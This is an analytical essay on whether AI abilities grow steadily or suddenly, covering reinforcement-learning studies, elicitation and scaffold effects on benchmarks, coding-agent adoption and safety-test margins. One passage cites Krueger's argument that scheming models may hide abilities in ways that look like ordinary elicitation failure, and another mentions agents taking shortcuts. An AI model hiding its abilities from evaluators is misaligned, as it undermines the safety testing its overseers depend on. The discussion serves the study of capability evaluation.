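The clearest case of training that built an ability involves a puzzle no model could have seen before. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2010 computer game about sorting robots into a programming task with its own invented language. On one family of these puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed all 12,800 tries (128 at each of 100 test problems), so its average chance of success per try was probably below 0.03%.

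Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, so Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This raised the rate of complete solutions slightly, though it stayed below 1%. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more training steps, then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

Here training built an ability that the model had, for practical purposes, lacked. The ability appeared suddenly, which complicates the idea that building must be gradual. Those 450 flat steps amount to about 350,000 attempts at the researchers' default settings, and someone watching the success rate would have had little warning of the jump. However, the jump covered only one family of puzzles, and people had to devise a reward that let the model start learning.

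Other researchers have got models past the same obstacle with hints. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability and gives small amounts of guidance from a teacher so that some attempts succeed. Reinforcement learning then reinforces the new approach. This widened the range of problems the model could solve.

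What models learn this way transfers poorly to unfamiliar kinds of problems. In the study by Sun and colleagues, trained models could handle somewhat harder puzzles and combinations of familiar skills, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) had found the same in mathematics. Training on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but accuracy on problems that needed a new approach stayed near zero in most cases.

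Agents might benefit more from training, because they can gather information as they go. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, and repeating the first search won't help. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool on 200 questions. Given 64 tries at each of 100 new questions that needed two linked searches, the trained model solved 81, compared with 77 before training.

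Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of ability, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training hadn't covered, the model gained three and lost three, so some gains and losses occur even without relevant training. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning beat imitation. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine linked-search questions that a version trained on worked examples could not, and failed only one that the other version solved.

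### How much a rare success proves

All of these comparisons treat one success in many tries as a sign of ability, but random guessing also succeeds with enough tries. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would hit the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, and within 8,192 tries almost always. When Wu and colleagues gave models 8,192 tries at the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93% of the problems and the ProRL model 83%. The difference is three problems out of 30, and may only show that the starting model's final answers were more varied.

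Luck can't explain most of what base models achieve in a few hundred tries. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K arithmetic problems and five of six AIME problems. They also found that base models caught up with trained models in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

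Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how many tries it gets. A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct solution to almost any problem. With unlimited tries, it would solve nearly everything, and by that standard reinforcement learning could never add an ability. Researchers therefore have to limit the number of tries, and a sensible limit depends on whether there is a way to pick out the right answer. One success in 256 tries may be enough for a programmer with a good set of tests, but not for a lawyer who has to read all 256 drafts.

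The difference between unlocking an ability and building one also blurs when a task has many steps. Suppose a problem requires five good decisions, and a base model makes each of them correctly 10% of the time. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.1^5, or 0.001% (the bottom row of the table above), so it would almost certainly fail in 256 tries. If training raises each decision to 90%, the model solves the problem 59% of the time. Training taught no new step, since the base model already got each one right sometimes, but it made a practically impossible problem one that the model usually solves.

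Some experiments show models combining old skills in this way. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could use more numbers than they had in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult.

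Training may therefore unlock much more ability on long tasks than tests on short problems suggest. A base model that has all the parts of a skill can improve enormously once training teaches it to choose among them. This makes fast gains from cheap training more plausible, and a base model's failure in a few hundred tries is only weak evidence that the gains will be slow.

### One domain at a time

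Another view is that companies now add abilities separately, by building training tasks for each. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that models become good at what they practise, and that they increasingly practise in purpose-built environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, which makes these environments, says each one comes from one engineer spending a week on one observed failure. Reed quotes Zhengdong Wang, who says that larger models used to bring whole bundles of abilities, but "now we put in the work to unlock each one".

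If that is right, progress should be steady but uneven. A thousand engineers who each fix one failure a week would fix about 50,000 a year, and doubling that rate would take about twice as many engineers. Each fix might bring a sudden improvement on its own task, as on the puzzles that Sun and colleagues studied, but thousands of small jumps at different times would add up to a fairly smooth rise. This would also help explain why AI's recent acceleration has been clearest in mathematics and programming, where automatic scoring is easiest.

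AI systems might build the environments themselves, which would reduce the need for engineers. Reed doubts that this would work outside programming. Published code is the work itself, but for most other jobs the internet holds descriptions and advice and few records of anyone doing the job. An AI also can't score practice negotiations if it can't tell whether a negotiation went well. Even in programming, automatic scoring makes mistakes. On one widely used test of software repairs, the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept. Reed concludes that developers will have to collect the missing data by putting AI to work in ordinary businesses, so AI would progress only as fast as businesses adopt it.

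The argument relies heavily on Mechanize's account, and the company has a commercial reason to describe progress as a long list of environments that somebody has to build. Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than the essay assumes, but would have expected AI companies to show this by now. This inference is weak because those companies publish little about how they train their best models.

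In the published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan agreed that the thing to watch is how well AI transfers what it learns in games or simulations to open-ended work. Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks AI will have to learn many jobs inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can improve. He said that strong transfer would count against his view. Cotra, who studies risks from AI, worries that companies will get such transfer from simulated tasks and their own internal use of AI. They could then release a system that handles unfamiliar work more flexibly than earlier products had given any reason to expect.

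The small experiments mostly support Narayanan. Training on web-style searches did not improve mathematics in the study by Zhai and colleagues, and the models in both *OMEGA* and the study by Sun and colleagues were weakest at new strategies. But those researchers trained small models on a few kinds of task, while a large company can train a much bigger model on thousands. Language models became general only after pre-training on very varied text. If reinforcement learning works the same way, the first several thousand environments might each improve little beyond their own task, and later ones might start to improve work that nobody had built an environment for. Progress would then speed up without any new technique, and scores on the practised tasks would not predict this.

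## How much ability is still unused, and whether it could come out suddenly

Even if companies have to train new abilities one domain at a time, their released models may be able to do more than anyone has seen. Much of what models are already known to do also goes unused. These two gaps could close at very different speeds. A new scaffold can raise a model's scores in a day, while a company may need years to change how its staff work.

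### The 2025 argument over elicitation

Gabriel Alfour (2025) argued in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* that AI companies create an overhang by starting on each new model before they understand the last. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the abilities that people have since found in it. Finding them took better prompts, better scaffolds and study of the model's internals, and companies now replace their models long before such work is finished. Alfour had seen the same thing while researching open models at the company Conjecture. People tend to assume that an ability they haven't seen doesn't exist, so Alfour expects them to keep underestimating the overhang.

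The most detailed reply disagreed about the trend. The commenter guessed that the gap had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now does much of the elicitation before a model's release. This training rewards whatever gets the right answer, so it should bring out most of what a model can do on the kinds of task it covers. The commenter thought the gap might be larger on messy work that is hard to check. Spending far more on each answer, perhaps as much as a person's wages, might also give people the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, though the cost would make this somewhat impractical.

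That range lies between the steady and sudden predictions, but it is only a guess about GPT-5. The commenter reasoned that GPT-5's highest reasoning setting was already fairly expensive and probably not a terrible use of computing power, so there wasn't much room for improvement. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objected that this doesn't follow. A setting can be a reasonable use of money and still be far from the best one.

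The room for easy gains from adding reinforcement learning compute seems smaller than it was. A commenter reported that xAI had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training. A company that splits its compute equally between the two can at most double its reinforcement learning by moving all its pre-training compute into it, whereas DeepSeek used so little on R1 that it could have increased the amount many times over. Another participant said the rise of reasoning models had shown an overhang in post-training, but that it was unclear how much remained.

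A sceptic asked Alfour to name something useful that current models could do but nobody was eliciting. Alfour listed methods, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding, rather than the tasks the sceptic had wanted. Alfour also predicted that in three years people would know much more about what to do with models. In the sceptic's experience, models failed at difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because their thinking was shallow, and a scaffold could do little about that. A detailed prompt for one task also supplies some of the intelligence the task requires, so any success is not entirely due to the model.

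Alfour's comparison over three years can't settle the question, because the models will improve along with the ways of using them. Another participant proposed a cleaner question, whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible elicitation. METR came close to testing this with GPT-4 in 2024, and most of the improvement came from OpenAI's post-training, with much less from METR's own scaffolds. One participant concluded that waiting six months for a better-trained model had helped more than METR's work on scaffolding.

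The amount of unused ability probably varies a great deal between tasks. Anthropic makes a lot of money from programming and has worked hard on its coding agent, Claude Code. Far less work has gone into Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, or the AI Village, a public project in which models operate computers. One commenter guessed that Claude Code had received at least ten times as many hours of work, and that many of the models' blunders in the other two projects came from weak elicitation. Similarly, after its model Claude ran a small shop badly, Anthropic wrote that better prompts and easier tools could probably fix many of its mistakes. But another commenter pointed out that models may be worse at operating computers than at writing code, in which case the blunders are weak evidence of hidden ability.

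Krueger argued that the gap could grow because today's elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced system, and might stop working gradually. Researchers often assume that a model will hide its abilities only if it is scheming (secretly working against its overseers), and that they would notice the scheming. Krueger suspected that scheming comes in degrees and can look like an ordinary failure of elicitation. He called the argument new and did not hold it strongly.

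### Changing the scaffold and nothing else

SWE-bench contains real software problems, and one widely used version has 500. A model writes a change to the program, and automatic tests check whether it works. Vals AI, which runs model tests, notes that scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model, so it uses the same bare agent for every model. In the discussion of Alfour's post, a commenter compared two results for Claude Opus 4. The model scored 67% with a minimal scaffold that only let it type commands, and the higher result was 74%. The 7-point difference is about a fifth of the problems the model failed with the minimal scaffold. If this is typical, better scaffolding helps a well-trained coding model but does not bring out much unused ability.

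CORE-Bench gave a very different result. It tests whether an agent can take the code and data behind a scientific paper, get the code to run and answer questions about the results. Sayash Kapoor's team had built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models fairly, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with it. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did far better in Claude Code. Kapoor (2025) reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the score rose to 78% with no change to the model. The same switch affected other Claude models differently.

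| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Change with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | +14 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost −10 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | +18 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | +36 points |

The 36-point gain overstates how far the frontier moved. The best earlier score with CORE-Agent was 51%, so the record rose by 27 points. Sonnet 4.5, an older model, scores 62% in Claude Code, so about 11 of those 27 points were probably available before Opus 4.5 came out, and the other 16 came with the new model.

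Kapoor's team weren't sure why the scaffold mattered so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped less capable models, may have hindered a stronger one. In that case, the new scaffold mostly removed an obstacle the testers had created.

Grading errors had also hidden some of the model's ability. When the team designed the test, the best agents scored about 20%, and nobody noticed that the grader rejected some correct answers. After the team accepted eight such answers and removed one impossible task, the score rose from 78% to 95%. All this happened within about two weeks of the original result. Christiano would expect people to find a large, easy gain that quickly on a well-known test, but anyone who had relied on the published 42% would have badly underestimated the model.

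Better models may also need less scaffolding. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026) describes rebuilding a coding agent with only two tools, a command line (Bash) and a media viewer. The rebuilt agent completed about as many tasks as before. The trial was informal, but it fits Clark's comment about Mythos that a new model may do without elicitation what earlier models did only with it. Such an ability is no longer latent, and any remaining overhang has to lie in things that nobody has yet trained models to do.

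Clark thinks a great deal of ability is still unused. In *Import AI 438*, published in December 2025, he used the phrase "cyber capability overhang" for the results of a security test by researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI. They asked ten security professionals and several AI agents to look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals each found between 3 and 13 confirmed weaknesses, for a total of 49 different ones. ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had built for this kind of work, performed at about the professionals' level. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS also did much better than existing scaffolds, three of which found nothing.

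Those zeros exaggerate the gap in ability, because two of the three scaffolds scored zero when the model refused the task, and a refusal doesn't measure skill. The third got stuck early because its plan was too rigid, which is better evidence that a scaffold can hide a model's ability. The comparison with people is more informative, although it covers only ten people and one network. Before the study, someone who judged AI by general-purpose agents would have had little reason to expect professional-level results.

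Clark compares a scaffold to the management structure that helps people work well together, and thinks good managers could build many more scaffolds. If he is right, the remaining gains are spread across hundreds of professions, each with its own way of organising work. They would then be more likely to come from a long series of separate improvements than from one general release, unless a single scaffold worked in every profession.

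A limited budget can also hide ability. METR has charted how long a task an agent can manage for a given amount of money. According to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, those curves show how agents perform when cut off early. An agent might leave an essential part of a task until its budget is almost gone, and so look useless at half the budget. An agent designed for the smaller budget could do much better.

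### A coding overhang

In late 2025, programmers began to describe a gap between what coding agents could do and what even experts knew how to get from them. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* (2025), an online post from 27 December, starts with a message from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools that had appeared over the past year. In an interview published ten weeks earlier, he had called the output of such models "slop" and said he mostly preferred autocomplete, which only suggests the next piece of code. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 between the interview and the message.

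Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, reported that the agent wrote every line of the 259 sets of code changes he made in thirty days. He has an obvious interest in promoting it, and many of the changes may have been small. He also observed that new colleagues sometimes used the model best, because they didn't remember what older models couldn't do. This kind of overhang comes from users' habits, and it grows whenever models improve faster than people revise their expectations. Cherny said he had to revise his every month or two.

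Several replies agreed that people were getting less from the agents than they could. One commenter got noticeably better code just by telling Claude Code to review its own work. The same person thought organisations were an even bigger bottleneck, because nobody had designed their routines for AI agents. Another commenter spent a few hours on design documents, and the agent then did what they considered weeks of coding in a few hours.

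Other programmers described limits that better use might not remove. One had asked Opus 4.5 to plan how a program should recover when a user lost the connection. The agent couldn't find a working solution. After the programmer supplied one, the agent wrote it into the plan but then did not implement it. Another typed only about 1% of their code by hand but still had to choose its structure and stop the agent from taking shortcuts.

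The tenfold figure is one person's impression, and it combines unused ability with the arrival of a better model. By February 2026, Karpathy attributed more of the gain to the model. He wrote, in a passage that Willison reposted, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", because the models had become more coherent and persistent on long tasks. If he is right, the gain came mostly from new ability, not from unused ability in earlier models.

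The improvement may not have been large. *November Inflection* (2026), one programmer's account of giving up writing code by hand after almost four decades, quotes Willison's view that the models got "incrementally better" and crossed an invisible line. A slight rise in reliability per step has the same effect in the 50-step task. The CORE-Bench results also fit this view, since Opus 4.5 scored 16 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 in the same scaffold, which is a sizable gain but far smaller than a change from not working to working.

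One commenter on the coding post looked for a jump in METR's time horizons with a standard statistical test that tries each possible date for a break in the trend. The commenter found a break at Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, when the doubling time fell from about eight months to five, and none after it. If there had been no break, a result that strong would have come up about 3% of the time. The test could hardly have detected a break at Opus 4.5, though, because the model was a month old and there were almost no later results. So the data are consistent with steady progress in ability through late 2025, but they don't rule out a jump at the very end.

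### Whether the sonic boom came

Programming in the winter of 2025–26 is the closest example so far of Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom", a jump in economic value once AI becomes easy to adopt. Karpathy switched from autocomplete to agents in about two months, and the programming profession, which had got modest help from AI for several years, began to reorganise around it.

Programmers could adopt agents quickly partly because they already had ways to catch a bad worker's mistakes. Code goes through automatic tests and review by colleagues no matter who wrote it, and people can undo a change. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu writes that agents do things that would get a person fired immediately, and that his response is to start a thousand more. That makes sense only where mistakes do little damage. The existing checks made it easy to drop agents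 in, but the agents are less independent than Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker because people still steer them.

Outside programming, OpenAI's figures from January 2026 show a wide gap between what models can do and how people use them, but no boom. OpenAI reported that the best models could do about 70% of the tasks in GDPval, its test of work from 44 occupations, as well as an expert in the field. Yet 12% of active users of the business version of ChatGPT had never used it to search. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as much reasoning text as the typical subscriber to the $20-a-month plan. Differences between countries were smaller, at about threefold between leading and lagging ones, and were widest in coding. Leading countries were only 46% ahead of a typical one in writing messages about general information or creative media.

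Income doesn't explain the whole pattern. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. But these figures cover only people with that $20 plan, and in a poorer country someone who pays that much is probably an unusually keen user. The ranking may therefore reflect who subscribes more than how people in each country work.

Osborne (2026) says in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that differences in AI use already lead to differences in productivity. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the programme for governments at OpenAI, which would benefit if they accepted this claim. His evidence is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. Those people may have had jobs better suited to AI, and saving time does not necessarily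 increase output. OpenAI also expects AI to enable double-digit economic growth. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, which would be extraordinary but too slow to meet Christiano's test of doubling in four years.

Some of the gap may contain no hidden value. Willison quotes Evans's remark that if people use a chatbot only a couple of times a week and can't think what else to do with it, it hasn't changed their lives. On this view, a model's ability to write a legal brief has no hidden value for someone who never needs one. Clark would answer that people have to find the uses for themselves, which takes access, curiosity and spare time. He built a predator-prey simulation in an evening. The first version took about five minutes and would once have taken him weeks. He predicted that by the summer of 2026, people who worked with the best AI would feel as if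 they lived in a parallel world.

Organisations also change slowly. Even in programming, new routines take a long time to invent and introduce, according to the commenter on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* who saw organisations as the bigger bottleneck. Other fields may take longer to change, because hospitals and ministries, for example, have few equivalents of automatic tests and would have to create them before they could trust an agent.

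So far the evidence supports a sudden jump in AI adoption in only one occupation. AI revenue was behind Aschenbrenner's schedule in March 2026, but that was only about four months after Opus 4.5 came out, too soon for the figure to reflect much reorganisation. A wider jump would require many organisations to change at about the same time. If every insurer needs its own new checks, rules and training, each may change abruptly, but they will do so in different years, and adoption across the economy will rise gradually. If one product supplied both the AI worker and the checks on its work, thousands of companies could start using it in the same quarter. Progress in checking AI's work therefore matters at least as much to the speed of adoption as progress in the work itself.

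### How much margin a safety test needs

A score on a test of dangerous abilities is a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to run the same model. Many safety policies set a red line, a level of ability at which a developer must add protections or stop. Alfour worries most that by the time a model visibly reaches the line, its untapped abilities may already be far past it.

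Suppose a developer's threshold is 60% on some test and a model scores 45%. If the best untried scaffold would add 7 points, as on SWE-bench, the model could score 52%, and the developer still has time. If it would add 36 points, as it did for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, the model could score 81% and was already above the threshold when it was tested. Point gains on one test don't transfer to another, but both of these came from real scaffolds on leading models in the same year.

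If hidden abilities emerge steadily, a developer can base the margin on how much its past models improved after release, choosing a figure near the top of that range and revising it as new results come in. If they emerge suddenly, past gains are a poor guide because the gain that matters is larger than any so far. A margin wide enough to cover it might rule out harmless models, so developers would have to rely more on repeated testing and on being able to withdraw a model.

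The commenter who thought the gap had shrunk suggested estimating it from a model's performance on tasks that its developers have trained heavily, such as programming. The estimate assumes that, with better elicitation, the model could do as well on messy tasks that they have neglected. If the model would be safe even at that upper limit, nobody has to know exactly how much of its skill transfers. This works well for abilities hidden by neglect, but a new technique that improves performance on the heavily trained tasks also raises the limit. The method would therefore have failed in the summer of 2024, when the limit would have come from subjects like mathematics, where reasoning training was about to raise scores sharply.

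Krueger accepts that such rough bounds are useful but thinks they can't provide high assurance, because they cover only the kinds of failure people have thought of. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists ways that even fine-tuning could miss an ability. Testers may train a model to imitate human solutions when it would do better with a strategy no person would use, or they may have too few examples for the training to work. The post concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

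Kapoor points out that companies can fine-tune their models to suit their own scaffolds, and that most don't disclose which scaffold they used for a published score. An independent evaluator who runs every model in the same neutral scaffold gets a fair comparison between models, but may badly underestimate each one. With CORE-Agent, for example, Opus 4.5 looked weaker than the older Opus 4.1. A test of the most a model can do should therefore use the developer's own scaffold as well as the best public ones, with a generous budget, and someone should check the failures for marking errors.

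Alfour thinks this creates a dilemma for testers. If they elicit too little of a model's ability, they create false confidence, and if they elicit it well and publish their methods, they help everyone build stronger systems. They could publish the score and keep the method private, as one commenter suggested for the extreme case of an old model that turned out to give dangerous help when prompted in a strange way.

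The needed margin also depends on whether the developer can withdraw or restrict a model after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can test it again whenever a better scaffold appears, and restrict it if the result is alarming. Alfour hopes people will have built the means for such rollbacks before any pause in AI development, during which existing models might keep improving through better use alone. A commenter replied that a model whose weights are already public cannot be rolled back. The margin for such a model has to cover everything people learn to do with it for as long as copies exist.
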